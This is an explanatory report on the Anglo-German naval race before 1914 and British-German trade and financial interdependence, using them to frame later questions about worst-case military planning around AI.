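# The Anglo-German Naval Race and Economic Interdependence, and What They Suggest About AI and Worst-Case Military Planning

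## What was the Anglo-German naval race, and what does it mean to plan against capabilities?

The Anglo-German naval race was a contest in warship building between the British and German empires in the years before the First World War. Germany started it with two Navy Laws, in 1898 and 1900, which committed the country to a large battle fleet. Britain had the strongest navy in the world and relied on it to protect its food imports and its empire, so it built to stay ahead. The race was most intense between 1908 and 1912 and had eased somewhat by August 1914, when the two countries went to war. They were among each other's largest trading partners throughout, and the race has become a standard case in debates about whether trade prevents war.

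### From the Navy Laws to August 1914

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who headed the Imperial Naval Office, created the German programme, and the emperor, Wilhelm II, enthusiastically supported it. Tirpitz hoped for a fleet that would make Britain prefer bargaining with Germany to fighting it. According to Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, the 1898 law provided for nineteen battleships and for the automatic replacement of each one after twenty-five years. The 1900 law doubled the number to thirty-eight, with 1920 as the deadline. A British government had to ask Parliament for ships one budget at a time, whereas Tirpitz could count on the money for years ahead once the Reichstag (the German parliament) had voted a law. Anyone in London could read in the law how many ships Germany meant to have, but the law left open how early the yards might start on them, and this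 mattered a great deal in 1909.

For several years Britain was fairly calm about this. It built warships mainly in response to France and Russia until well after 1906, according to Bönker (2015) in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*. Japan destroyed most of the Russian fleet in the war of 1904–05, and Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. These events left the German navy as Britain's main concern.

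During this reshuffling, in December 1906, the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, championed by John Fisher, the First Sea Lord, or professional head of the navy. According to the historian Eric Dorn Brose in 1914-1918-Online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, the ship displaced nearly 18,000 tons, against about 12,000 for the best earlier battleships, carried ten 12-inch guns instead of the usual four, and had turbines that drove it at twenty-one knots instead of eighteen. Later battleships of this all-big-gun type were also called dreadnoughts, and both countries measured the race by counting them. Fisher also introduced the battle cruiser, which had nearly as many big guns as a dreadnought but gave up armour for a speed of over twenty-five knots. Contemporary totals often combine the two types, and the term "capital ship" covers both.

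Britain invented the dreadnought, but the new type reduced the value of its long lead in older battleships. Sondhaus, like much of the British press at the time, goes further and claims that the older ships no longer counted, so Germany could start again almost level. That is an exaggeration, because Britain still had more good older ships. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, told the House of Commons that if every dreadnought in the world sank that night, British superiority would be greater than it was already (Hansard, *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*).

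Tirpitz kept expanding the German fleet by amending the law. A supplementary law in 1906 added six large cruisers to the planned fleet and allowed for bigger battleships. Another in 1908 cut the statutory life of a battleship to twenty years and turned the large cruisers into battle cruisers. It also raised the pace from three new capital ships a year to four for four years, after which it would drop to two. Britain, meanwhile, was slowing down. Many Liberals had campaigned in 1906 for lower arms spending and more social reform. The Liberal government paid for three capital ships in each of its first two programmes but asked for only two in 1908.

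By the end of that year the two countries had nearly the same number of dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction, which led to the naval scare of 1909. Reginald McKenna, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the cabinet minister for the navy), asked for six new ships, and the Admiralty soon raised that to eight. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, supported the bigger programme. Churchill, then President of the Board of Trade, wanted the money for social programmes and held out for four. Parliament eventually paid for all eight, and Australia and New Zealand each offered to pay for one more.

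Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who became German chancellor in July 1909, kept seeking a naval settlement despite Tirpitz's resistance. A visit to Berlin by the British war minister, Richard Haldane, in February 1912 produced no agreement, and in June the Reichstag passed another supplementary law. Churchill, who had taken over McKenna's post, went through it clause by clause for the Commons in a speech recorded in Hansard as *Additional Number of Men and Boys*. The three extra battleships worried him less than the gain in readiness. A third squadron in permanent service would raise the active battle fleet from seventeen battleships to twenty-five. Churchill said nearly four-fifths of the German navy would be "instantly and constantly ready for war."

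After 1912 the race slackened in some respects. Germany's annual programme fell from four capital ships in each year from 1908 to 1911 to two in 1912 and three in 1913. Brose reports in 1914-1918-Online that German shipbuilding budgets fell by 15 per cent after 1911 because the money was going to the army. In 1913 Germany spent £78.3 million on its army and £23.8 million on its navy, while Britain spent £48.8 million on its navy. In March 1913 The Spectator reported Churchill as saying that the two governments practically agreed on the relative size of their fleets for the next three or four years, though they had struck no bargain. Yet when an MP asked him in February 1914 whether Germany had cut back, he replied that there had been no reduction at all, since the 1912 law had added three battleships (Hansard, 1914). Germany was starting fewer ships than in the peak years, but its programme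 was still larger than the 1908 law had laid down.

Britain declared war on Germany on 4 August 1914, after a crisis that began when Bosnian Serbs assassinated the Austrian heir and that drew in Austria-Hungary, Russia, Germany and France. Historians dispute how much the naval race contributed. Sondhaus held that Britain's determination to win the race made war with Germany inevitable. Bönker thinks the race did not cause the decision for war, though it created distrust that left less room for diplomacy. Brose thinks it played a direct part in bringing Britain into a war that had already started on the continent. The inevitability claim is the hardest to reconcile with the dates, because the outcome of the race was fairly clear by 1910 and the two countries got through the Moroccan crisis of 1911 without fighting. Bönker adds that many historians of the Royal Navy now give Germany a smaller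 place in British policy than older books did.

The table counts dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers together.

| Date | Britain, built and building | Germany, built and building | Britain, completed | Germany, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1908 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Spring 1911 | 27 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| August 1914 | 45 | 26 | 29 | 18 |

The "built and building" totals for 1908 and 1911 are from Sondhaus, and those for 1914 are from Bönker. The totals for completed ships are added up from the ship-by-ship list in Sondhaus's appendix, leaving out the Blücher, a German hybrid that the British counted as a battle cruiser and the Germans did not. Other sources give different totals. The Naval-History.Net page *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914* gives 34 British ships against 24 German because it includes ships still being finished in 1914 and two that Britain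 seized from Turkey. Churchill gave the Commons figures of 25 against 14 for 1 April 1914 (Hansard, 1914). For Britain, he counted only ships in home waters and included the Lord Nelsons, a slightly older type.

### What a rival could do

The row for 1908 shows that Britain had four of the new ships at sea and Germany had none, but that Britain led by only one when ships under construction are included. The Admiralty worried about the ships under construction, and it worried even more about how many ships Germany could finish by 1912 if its yards and gun works ran at full capacity, a number that nobody could look up.

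Capability-based planning means sizing one's forces by what a rival could do, whatever it says it intends. McKenna reasoned this way when he presented the naval budget in March 1909. According to The Spectator (1909), he admitted that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building. He therefore argued from Germany's "constructive power", which was so great that British yards would struggle to keep level. Defence writers call such shipyards and gun works latent capacity, meaning industry that a government could turn to military output.

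The argument for planning against capabilities is that an emperor can change his mind in a week, and a country that waits for signs of hostility before it starts building ships will get them too late. In his 1912 speech to the Commons on the new German law, Churchill said that a large ship took two to three years to build and sometimes four, that a dock took more than four, and that an officer needed six or seven years of training. A fleet could go into action as soon as its crews had brought the ammunition up to the guns.

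Planning against capabilities still involved judging intentions, though. Britain's old rule was to match the next two strongest navies combined, and by 1912 it had become customary to count the American navy as one of the two. Churchill thought this made the rule much less sensible, and he preferred to measure against Germany alone. So British planners first made a political judgement about which country they might have to fight, and only then stopped asking what that country wanted.

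A worst-case assumption goes further than capability-based planning by taking the most dangerous reading of a rival that the evidence allows. Planners often combine the two, but they could also size a fleet by the most likely estimate of German output instead of the highest. In March 1909 Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, used an estimate close to the highest. He argued that Germany had spent immense sums on slips, docks and machinery, and he assumed that it would build as fast as Britain could. The Spectator (1909) and a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive, both give his resulting forecast that in December 1910 Britain would have ten dreadnoughts and Germany thirteen. By Sondhaus's list, Britain had completed ten by that date, as Balfour had forecast, but Germany had completed only five.

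If Balfour had been right and Britain had done nothing, it could have lost its food supply and its independence, whereas building ships in response to a false alarm meant only that it had paid for some it did not need that year. This reasoning is hard to reject inside a defence ministry. Its weakness is that the rival's planners can see the extra ships and reason the same way.

The race was partly a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make another less safe, so that both arm. Tirpitz's office was frank about this in an official draft of February 1900 on "Securing Germany against an English Attack," available in German History in Documents and Images' *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900). It observed that England had no army to protect it if its home fleet was destroyed, and concluded that Germany would be secure once it had a battle fleet able to threaten that destruction.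 On this reasoning, Germany could be safe only if Britain was in danger. Britain responded with more ships, and by 1909, Bönker writes, Germans feared an imminent British strike while the British suspected Germany of secretly speeding up its building. In a pure security dilemma both sides want only to be safe, but Tirpitz also wanted a lever that would make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power.

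In this report, planning against capabilities means what McKenna and Churchill did when they asked what a particular country, Germany, could do. The comparison with AI uses the same sense. American readers may know the phrase "capabilities-based planning" differently. Since 2001 the Pentagon has used it for deciding what its own forces should be able to do, such as defend bases against missiles or strike at long distance, whoever the opponent turns out to be.

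### The puzzle

Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other during these years of worst-case planning. British plans even included cutting off that trade. Bönker notes that planners worked out schemes for a naval blockade and economic warfare against Germany. It is not obvious whether the trade softened the planning a little or made no difference to it.

Some people now expect AI to create so much wealth that rival powers would gain little by fighting or by racing for advantage. This report calls that claim the abundance argument. Would that much wealth change the assumptions of a defence planner who asks what a rival's AI industry could do, as McKenna asked what the German yards could do?

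## How much did Britain and Germany depend on each other's trade and finance?

In 1913 Britain and Germany each did roughly a tenth of their foreign trade with the other. German merchants, banks and shipowners also relied on London for credit and insurance. The loss each country would have suffered from a break is harder to estimate, because only some of this business was easy to replace.

### A tenth of each country's trade

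The usual yardstick is trade dependence, a country's trade with one partner divided by its total trade. The political scientists Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, write it for a country i and its partner j as:

dependence of i on j = (i's exports to j + i's imports from j) ÷ (all of i's exports and imports)

Their table puts trade between Britain and Germany in 1913 at 583 million dollars. By their percentages, this was 10.0 per cent of Britain's total trade and 11.8 per cent of Germany's, which implies totals of about 5,837 million and 4,951 million dollars. The percentage was slightly higher for Germany because Germany traded less overall.

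Other pairs from Gartzke and Lupu's table were much more lopsided:

| A and B, 1913 | Trade between them (million dollars) | A's dependence on B | B's dependence on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany | 583 | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| Germany and Russia | 670 | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 459 | 9.3% | 37.0% |
| Britain and France | 416 | 7.1% | 14.1% |
| France and Germany | 345 | 11.7% | 7.0% |

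Trade between Germany and Russia was only about 15 per cent larger than trade between Britain and Germany. But Russia's total trade was less than a third of Germany's, so trade with Germany made up nearly half of it. As a share of total trade, Russia depended on Germany more than three times as much as Germany depended on Russia, whereas Britain and Germany depended on each other almost equally.

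Gartzke and Lupu label the money figures as 2008 dollars, which cannot be right. They took the data from the Correlates of War project, and Barbieri and Keshk (2016), in *Trade (v4.0)*, describe that project's figures as current dollars, meaning dollars of the year in which the trade took place. A table of German trade in 1913 in John Maynard Keynes's *The economic consequences of the peace* supports this. It shows that Germany sold Britain £71.9 million of goods and bought £43.8 million, a total of £115.7 million, or about 563 million dollars at the exchange rate of the time. American prices rose roughly twentyfold between 1913 and 2008, so 583 million dollars of 2008 money would have been worth less than £6 million in 1913. The mislabelling does not affect the ratios, because both numbers in each ratio are in the same unit.

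Other figures support the ratios fairly well. Keynes's table gives 11.1 per cent for Germany's dependence on Britain, and British government figures for 1910 work out at 11.4 per cent for Germany and 10.2 per cent for Britain. The comparison with Russia is less certain for Germany. In Keynes's table, Germany's trade with Russia was no larger than its trade with Britain, which would put German dependence on Russia at 11 per cent instead of 13.5.

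A tenth of foreign trade matters more to a country that trades a great deal, as Britain and Germany both did. Gartzke and Lupu cite estimates that foreign trade before the war equalled 52 per cent of national product in Britain and 38 per cent in Germany, against 16 per cent in Austria-Hungary, though another estimate they cite puts Britain at 43.5 per cent. At a tenth of these totals, Anglo-German trade came to something like 4 or 5 per cent of national income in each country. That is an upper limit on the income directly involved, because trade statistics count the full price of a cargo. The price of cotton yarn that a Lancashire mill sold to Germany, for example, included the cost of raw cotton grown abroad.

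Germany was also spreading its exports across more markets, though not its imports. The best-known contemporary figures come from Edgar Crammond's *The Economic Relations of the British and German Empires* (1914), published the month before Britain entered the war. Econbrowser's *Trends in German Trade on the Eve of World War I* reproduces the part on the direction of German trade. The British Empire, Russia, France and Italy, all at war with Germany by the end of 1916, together took 48.1 per cent of German exports in 1900 but only 38.0 per cent in 1911. Their share of German imports hardly changed, rising from 42.1 to 43.7 per cent. Crammond concluded that Germany was "much less dependent upon any one single market than she was in 1900."

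German sales to the British Empire kept rising in value, though, and Germany's new customers were mostly in the rest of the world, not among its allies. Total German trade grew from £324 million in 1888 to £983 million in 1912 by Crammond's count, while British trade doubled to £1,120 million. In 1913 Britain alone was still Germany's biggest single customer, buying 14.2 per cent of its exports, according to Keynes, followed by Austria-Hungary with 10.9 per cent. Britain supplied only 8.1 per cent of German imports, well behind the United States and Russia.

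### Sugar, dyes and wool

In 1911 British officials asked what would happen if trade with Germany stopped. The Board of Trade prepared an assessment, using figures for 1910, for the subcommittee on trading with the enemy of the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's main body for war planning. According to Mariya Grinberg's account of the assessment in *Trade in War*, Britain kept £58 million of German goods for its own use, a tenth of its imports, and sold Germany £37 million of its own produce, about a twelfth of its exports. Another £25 million of goods passed through Britain on the way to or from Germany. Much of what went to Germany this way was wool, rubber, fur, leather and coffee from other countries.

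The Board then asked who else could supply or buy each product. About 44 per cent of Britain's imports from Germany were goods for which Germany was the main supplier. These included toys, hosiery, furs and silk goods, which a country can do without for a while, but also unrefined beet sugar, coal-tar dyes and steel bars, which British factories used as materials. The Board thought home producers could make up the loss of clothing, rubber and earthenware, but not of clocks, electric lamps, mixed silks, dyes or sugar. Sugar was the worst case, because the Board did not expect the rest of the world to have enough to spare if Germany stopped exporting.

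Nearly two-thirds of what Germany bought from Britain consisted of goods for which Britain was the main supplier, such as salted herring, cotton yarn, heavy woollens, tinplate and spinning machinery. Germany would have found these hard to replace, but the Board doubted that losing them would put much pressure on the country, since none was an essential food or a raw material that German industry had to have. British exporters had other outlets, as Germany was the main market for less than a sixth, by value, of what they sold there.

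Wool was Germany's weak point. Germany imported wool and yarn from Britain, and most of its raw wool came from British colonies. South American wool was of a different type, and German mills would have had to buy new machinery to process it.

So each country had a product it could use to hurt the other, and the Board concluded overall that Britain was "nearly as dependent on Germany" for imports as Germany was on Britain for exports. That conclusion suited the Board's argument for letting trade continue in wartime. The Admiralty thought Germany was very vulnerable because it imported half its wheat and all its cotton, jute and rubber. Most of those goods came from countries other than Britain, but they gave Britain leverage because they came by sea.

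Part of the Board's list proved correct in the early months of the war. The government banned direct trade with Germany, then licensed individual merchants to buy German goods that British industry could not get enough of elsewhere. Many of the licences were for aniline dyes, which textile and leather firms used. Grinberg notes that others were for potash compounds, whose uses included making explosives.

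### What Germany used London for

Customs figures leave out the services that London sold. The most important was short-term credit through the sterling bill of exchange, which financed about half of world trade just before the war, according to *The Origination and Distribution of Money Market Instruments* (Accominotti, Lucena-Piquero and Ugolini, 2021).

Suppose a Hamburg merchant is importing coffee from Santos. The Brazilian exporter wants money now, but the merchant will have none until the coffee arrives. The exporter therefore writes a bill ordering a London house to pay a fixed sum in pounds in three months. The London house, which has agreed to this with the merchant for a fee, signs the bill and becomes liable for it. Its signature makes the bill safe enough for a London dealer to buy at once, for slightly less than its face value, and the exporter gets cash. Shortly before the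 three months are up, the merchant sends the money to the London house, which pays whoever then holds the bill. London has guaranteed the debt and lent the money, even though the trade involves no British goods.

German firms used this system heavily. Kleinwort, the London house that guaranteed the most bills in 1906, kept a book of reports on its German customers. Accominotti and colleagues quote an entry on a family firm of leather and fur traders in Altona, near Hamburg, whose owners the informant thought "competent and respectable merchants." Foreign banks also wanted to guarantee bills themselves. Gillett Brothers, a bill dealer, recorded that 13.1 per cent of the bills it bought in 1906 were guaranteed by the London branches of foreign banks, not only German ones.

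German bankers had tried to escape this arrangement. The founders of the Deutsche Bank intended it to challenge the City of London in financing overseas trade, as James recounts in *The Nazi Dictatorship and the Deutsche Bank*, yet by 1873 the bank had opened a London agency. In *The London money market and non-British bank lending during the first globalisation*, Kisling and Molteni (2024) studied the Brasilianische Bank für Deutschland, which two German banks set up in 1887 to finance trade between Germany and Brazil. On average, 80 per cent of the credit it granted between 1889 and 1913 was in pounds. Kisling and Molteni also showed that conditions in London caused changes in how much credit the bank authorised in Brazil. To do so, they used the yearly rise in London's overnight interest rates in February and March, when British taxpayers drew down their bank deposits to pay the year's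 taxes.

This is good evidence that sterling was hard to displace, though it comes from one bank. It is weaker evidence that Germany could not have managed without London. The Brasilianische Bank could also get credit in Hamburg and Berlin, and it went to London when the terms there were better. Without London, it would have paid more for credit but could have stayed open.

Britain also depended on Germany. A London firm that had guaranteed a German merchant's bill had to pay when it fell due, whether or not the merchant's money arrived, so a war that stopped payments from Germany would leave British firms with the debt. German banks in London owed large sums too. The government told Parliament in August 1916 that the Deutsche Bank's London agency had paid about £10 million to British, Allied and neutral creditors since the outbreak of war (Hansard 1916). The wartime measures for paying off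 creditors also covered two other large German banks, the Dresdner and the Disconto-Gesellschaft. Reginald McKenna, the minister who had asked for more dreadnoughts in 1909, explained these measures to the Commons (Hansard, *German banks in London*).

In shipping, Germany was more Britain's competitor than its customer. Crammond estimated that Germany earned £30 million a year from shipping and Britain £100 million. Germany's share of the tonnage passing through the Suez Canal rose from 7.4 per cent in 1892 to 15.1 per cent in 1912. But many German ships were insured at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, or with British companies. The Committee of Imperial Defence's *Opinion of the Law Officers of the Crown* refers to "a very large amount" of German shipping insured in Britain but gives no percentage.

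Some of these policies covered war risks, and the subcommittee thought a few might cover capture by the British fleet. If the Royal Navy captured a German steamer, a London underwriter might owe its German owner the value of the ship. German newspapers warned in 1905 that British law would forbid the insurers to pay an enemy. The British underwriters responded with advertisements in the German press promising to pay punctually in war as in peace. The subcommittee asked the government's lawyers whether paying such a claim would be legal.

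### Why volume is a poor measure

A trade total counts a pound's worth of toys the same as a pound's worth of sugar, but the loss from a break in trade depends mostly on the cost of finding replacements. If Britain could have replaced all £58 million of its German imports at prices 10 per cent higher, the extra cost would have been £5.8 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of British national income, which Crammond put at £2,140 million. This hypothetical case leaves out lost exports and credit, but it shows how a country could lose a tenth of its trade at a cost much smaller than the value of that trade. The calculation does not work for sugar, because the Board of Trade doubted that replacements existed at any normal price.

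Gartzke and Lupu review Han Dorussen's argument that trade raises the cost of conflict most when the people and equipment behind it cannot easily move to other work. German wool mills with the wrong machines for South American wool are an example, whereas a coffee merchant can find another buyer within weeks.

Neutral countries made lost trade even easier to replace. The Board of Trade expected goods to keep moving between Britain and Germany through neutral ports even after a ban, limited mainly by the capacity of those ports and of neutral ships. Gowa and Hicks (2015), in *Commerce and Conflict*, found that the countries at war did turn to other partners after 1914, and that the cost of adjusting was small compared with their other war costs. This supports their more general conclusion that trade deters war less when countries can reach other markets. But almost any cost looks small beside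 those of the First World War, so the finding does not prove that the trade was unimportant to people making decisions in peacetime.

When one partner needs the trade far more, as Russia did in its trade with Germany, the other can threaten to cut it off. Britain and Germany needed their overall trade with each other too equally for that, but their dependence was uneven in particular goods and services. Britain needed German sugar and dyes, while Germany needed wool from the British Empire and found London's credit the cheapest available.

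Britain and Germany did a great deal of business with each other, but neither needed the other to keep its economy running. Gartzke and Lupu, who argue that economic ties did not really fail in 1914, describe the interdependent states of western Europe as joined by "dense trade and capital flows." In their data, trade between Britain and Germany was twice the average for the major western powers and Russia. German firms also borrowed, bought insurance and kept bank offices in London. As a share of total trade, however, the pair was close to the group's average of 10.3 per cent, and both countries had alternatives for all but a short list of goods.

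## Why did two trading partners arm against each other?

German and British naval leaders both believed that a stronger navy could take away their country's overseas trade. Supporters of the German fleet said the country's growing sea trade needed battleships to guard it, and British ministers thought their country could feed its people only while the Royal Navy controlled the sea. So the growth of trade, which gave each country a reason for peace, also gave its navy a stronger case for funding. Trade was only one cause, though. Tirpitz wanted a fleet that would win political concessions from Britain, and both countries had shipbuilders, newspapers and politicians who gained from a large navy.

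### Tirpitz's plan

When Tirpitz took office in 1897, the navy had just drawn up a building programme against France and Russia. He proposed to the emperor that Germany build against Britain instead. He argued that Germany had too few overseas bases for a cruiser war on British shipping, so it had to rely on a battle fleet between Heligoland, an island off the German North Sea coast, and the Thames. His office repeated the point in the draft memorandum of February 1900 published by German History in Documents and Images. The drafters regarded maritime trade as England's vulnerable point, but they thought Germany could never catch up in the bases and ships needed to attack it.

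Earlier German governments had also drawn up long naval programmes, but the Reichstag had only ever committed itself to the first year's instalment and had often cut the later ones. To secure the money, Tirpitz fixed his whole programme by law. Hurd (1915), a British naval journalist writing during the war, was hostile but set out Tirpitz's reasons fairly in *The German Fleet*. German yards and makers of armour and guns would not invest in equipment that was useful only for warships unless they could count on steady orders. Opponents objected that the Reichstag was giving away its power of the purse. They were right, because after 1898 the deputies could not reject the yearly naval budget without breaking their own law. The automatic replacement of old ships made this permanent. Under the twenty-year rule of 1908, a fleet of sixty large ships would need three new ones every year, whoever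 won the elections.

According to the risk theory, the German fleet was meant to make a sensible British government leave Germany alone. In the memorandum attached to the 1900 law, which Hurd prints in English, the Naval Office said Germany needed a battle fleet so strong that even the greatest sea power would run "such dangers as to imperil his position in the world" by attacking it. The fleet did not have to be as large as Britain's, for two reasons. A power with commitments all over the world could not normally bring all its ships to the North Sea. If it did, and won, it would lose so many ships that it would no longer be safe from other navies. In 1900 that meant France and Russia, which were allied with each other and were Britain's main rivals overseas.

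Tirpitz's office aimed to bring the German battle fleet to two-thirds of Britain's strength under the new law, up from the one-third expected under the 1898 law, according to the draft of February 1900. The drafters did not expect Britain to restore its lead by building more ships, because it had so many old ones to replace. The published translation puts these replacements at 11.5 million tons by 1920, "nearly three times" the German fleet under the law. That must be a slip for 1.15 million, since otherwise the German fleet would have come to almost four million tons. The drafters also expected Germany to keep two-thirds of its battle fleet in service and Britain only one-third, so if Britain had ninety ships and Germany sixty, Germany would have forty ready to fight and Britain thirty.

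While it was being built up, the German fleet would be big enough to alarm Britain but too weak to defend itself. Tirpitz called these years the "danger zone". In 1905 he considered openly requesting a fleet of fifty to sixty battleships, but he thought this might lead Britain to strike first, so he moved towards that size through amendments instead. The plan also required Germany to avoid quarrels with Britain for about twenty years. The emperor and the public lacked the patience for this, and the German government's challenges to France over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 pushed Britain and France closer together.

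In return, Tirpitz expected Britain to treat Germany as an equal. He told the emperor in 1899 that Britain would lose any inclination to attack and leave Germany free to pursue a great world policy. Pattee (2010), in *A Great and Urgent Imperial Service*, explains how this might have worked. Britain could not risk defeat in the North Sea, so it would have to keep its best ships there. That would leave the rest of the empire thinly defended and make it hard for Britain to interfere with what Germany did overseas.

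### Why it failed on its own terms

Tirpitz believed that Britain could neither pay for nor crew ninety battleships, according to Seligmann's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016). He had prepared for a contest in numbers, but the Royal Navy both built more ships than Germany and made each class bigger, faster and better armed, which raised the price of every ship Germany had to build in reply. The Liberal government raised taxes to pay for the ships and its social reforms in the People's Budget of 1909, even though this caused a constitutional crisis. The German government found it much harder to raise new revenue, as Bönker notes in 1914-1918-online, and critics inside and outside the government wanted the money for the army.

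By 1907, the diplomatic half of the risk theory no longer held. It depended on other hostile navies that could exploit Britain's weakness if it defeated Germany but suffered heavy losses. After Russia's naval defeat and Britain's settlements with France and Russia, no navy obviously filled that role, and Britain could bring its ships home.

The numbers were also wrong from the start. In 1894 Tirpitz himself had laid down that an attacking fleet needed to be one-third stronger than its opponent. The risk theory assumed that a defender one-third weaker than the attacker had a fair chance. These sound like the same ratio, but they are different:

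- A German fleet of 60 faces an enemy one-third stronger when Britain has 80 ships.
- A German fleet of 60 is one-third weaker than its enemy when Britain has 90 ships, and the British fleet is then half as large again as the German.

If 80 British ships were enough to win by the 1894 rule, the German fleet could hardly expect to do better against 90. Tirpitz later claimed that better training and technology would make up the difference, but he had no strong reason to expect a lasting advantage in either over the world's most experienced navy. In August 1914 Germany had 18 completed dreadnoughts and battle cruisers to Britain's 29. That was 62 per cent of British strength, fairly close to two-thirds, and Britain still went to war.

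Geography was probably the worst problem. The German fleet could do its damage only if the British came to fight it near the German coast, but the British Isles lie across both exits from the North Sea. Tirpitz had seen this difficulty in 1897, when he observed that in a war France could cut off most of Germany's imports in the Channel and north of Britain without coming any closer. Britain could do the same more easily, and by 1914 it planned to do so.

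It is also unclear how the fleet would have won Germany anything in peacetime. The historian Paul Kennedy asked whether it was supposed to cruise closer to Britain whenever there was a colonial dispute, and concluded that such pressure could not work. He suspected that Tirpitz really hoped to build a larger fleet than Britain's one day. Tirpitz may also have believed that every new battleship increased a country's political influence, whatever the ratio between the fleets. Neither explanation makes the risk theory sound, since Britain was bound to notice a German attempt to overtake it.

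### Trade as an argument for the German fleet

The Naval Office began its statement of the risk theory with trade and colonies, and said that only a battle fleet could protect them. Two years earlier it had told the Reichstag that the growth of population, industry, fisheries and foreign investment gave Germany more occasions for quarrels with other countries. Many educated Germans agreed. In December 1897 the sociologist Max Weber, who supported the first Navy Law, predicted that power alone would soon decide how much of the world market each country could use, and that German workers' livelihoods would depend on it. (The fear that foreign markets would close belongs to the later argument about trade expectations.)

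Germany relied on seaborne food and fibres, so its worry about blockade was reasonable. After the war Tirpitz wrote in *My Memoirs* that the country's "life-threads ran across the seas." But his fleet was poorly suited to protecting them. It could prevent a landing or a close blockade by waiting off the German coast, but it could not escort a grain ship past Scotland from there. In 1919 Weber concluded that a navy the size of France's would have been enough for defence.

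German naval writers also used trade to explain why Britain would attack. Hurd quotes Admiral von der Goltz, a former head of the naval staff, who said in 1900 that the British people were jealous of Germany's commercial development and knew that their naval dominance would not long outlast their commercial lead. A section heading in Tirpitz's *Erinnerungen* (1919), the German edition of his memoirs, pairs English economic jealousy with the danger zone. On this view, growth in German exports made a British attack more likely.

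The argument became vivid around the turn of 1900, during the Boer War, when British warships seized the German mail steamer *Bundesrath* and other German vessels off the African coast. The British government admitted the mistake and apologised, but the seizures had caused fury in Germany. Early in 1899 Tirpitz had assured a Reichstag committee that nobody intended a new navy plan, but later that year the government announced one that would double the fleet. Anger over the seizures helped him get it through.

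The fear of a surprise attack had a historical model. In 1807 Britain attacked Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, and took the Danish fleet to keep it out of French hands. *The Copenhagen Complex* (Steinberg, 1966) examines the German belief that Britain would do the same to Germany. Seligmann describes this as a regular theme of German popular culture, in which the Royal Navy appears without warning and destroys the young fleet in harbour. The fear was exaggerated but not foolish, since Fisher did suggest such an attack to King Edward VII, who rejected it. It helped Tirpitz make the case for more ships, but it also reminded him that building them too openly might provoke the attack.

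### Food and the British navy

Britain depended on the sea far more than Germany did. According to Pattee, it imported about a third of its vegetables, half of its meat and dairy products, more than three-quarters of its cereals, and all its tea, cocoa and sugar. British factories needed foreign raw materials, and many of the newest warships burned oil, nearly all of which came from abroad. Britain paid for these imports by exporting manufactured goods and coal, carrying other countries' cargoes, selling insurance and lending money. That income also depended on safe sea routes.

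Without its fleet, Germany would still have had the strongest army in Europe and land borders to trade across, whereas an enemy could have cut off Britain's food imports or landed an army there. British ministers therefore did not regard naval parity as fair, and a German fleet of even two-thirds of British strength frightened them in a way it would not have frightened a country able to feed itself.

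The position of the German fleet made matters worse. Seligmann points out that centuries of war with France had left Britain with well-defended Channel harbours, but most towns and dockyards on the North Sea had only rudimentary defences, and much of that coast was nearer to German naval ports than to British ones. Popular novelists, notably Erskine Childers and William Le Queux, wrote about a sudden German invasion, giving British readers a counterpart to Germany's Copenhagen fear.

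Besides Germany's battleships, the Admiralty worried about its fast Atlantic liners, which from 1901 it expected Germany to arm at the outbreak of war and send to hunt merchant ships. It responded by subsidising Cunard to build two even faster liners, the *Lusitania* and the *Mauretania*, which the navy could arm and send after the German ones. Later, under Churchill, it began putting guns on merchant ships. The threat was real, though smaller than the Admiralty supposed. Tirpitz's office had written off cruiser warfare against Britain, but the German navy did draw up plans for using the liners in this way.

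### British plans to cut off Germany's trade

British naval planners saw that Germany's trade was vulnerable too. Fisher called the British Isles a "sort of huge breakwater against German commerce", since German ships had to pass either through the Straits of Dover or round the north of Scotland. Most historians agree that the Royal Navy entered the war intending a distant blockade, closing those two exits instead of patrolling the German coast, but they disagree about how much more Britain had planned.

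Nicholas Lambert's *Planning Armageddon* (2012), reviewed by Epstein, Brobst and colleagues in *Roundtable XV-18* (2014), makes the boldest claim, that the Admiralty planned to use London's hold over German trade as a weapon. Merchants had regarded that hold as a convenience in peacetime. A traditional blockade stopped individual cargoes, and a captain had to establish who owned them and where they were going. By 1900 this was close to impossible, because merchants could change a cargo's buyer and destination by telegraph in mid-voyage. Lambert argues that the Admiralty therefore planned to deny Germany the services that moved the cargoes, above all British ships, insurance, credit and telegraph cables.

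The disruption would hurt Britain too, but Britain could keep using the system while shutting Germany out, and Germany could not do the same. A financial panic in 1907 had shown how fast a shock could spread. The planners wanted a short war because German industrial strength would count for more in a long one. Norman Angell, the best-known writer on the subject at the time, concluded from the same interdependence that war between advanced economies would be irrational, whereas the Admiralty, on Lambert's account, concluded that interdependence could help Britain win such a war.

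Lambert's main evidence for political backing is a meeting of the Committee of Imperial Defence in December 1912, attended by nine senior ministers including Herbert Asquith, the prime minister. The government later authorised the Admiralty to take certain measures as soon as war broke out. The measures came into force in August 1914, but within weeks the government began to abandon them. British bankers and shippers who could profit from selling to Germany lobbied through the Board of Trade. Neutral governments protested. American cotton growers, who had borrowed against their crop, could not get it to Europe, and President Woodrow Wilson faced elections in three months. He tried to put German ships sheltering in American ports under the American flag. The cabinet fell back on a more traditional blockade.

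The reviewers in the roundtable praised Lambert's archival work, but critics such as John W. Coogan, who wrote two replies, argue that Lambert's evidence and methods cannot support the claim that Britain believed in 1912 that it had a plan for a quick and bloodless victory. The records do seem to show that ministers approved measures against German trade, but it is less clear that they expected these measures to win the war. The same ministers sent an army to France in August 1914 and dropped much of the economic plan when it began to hurt British firms, which suggests they did not think it would be decisive.

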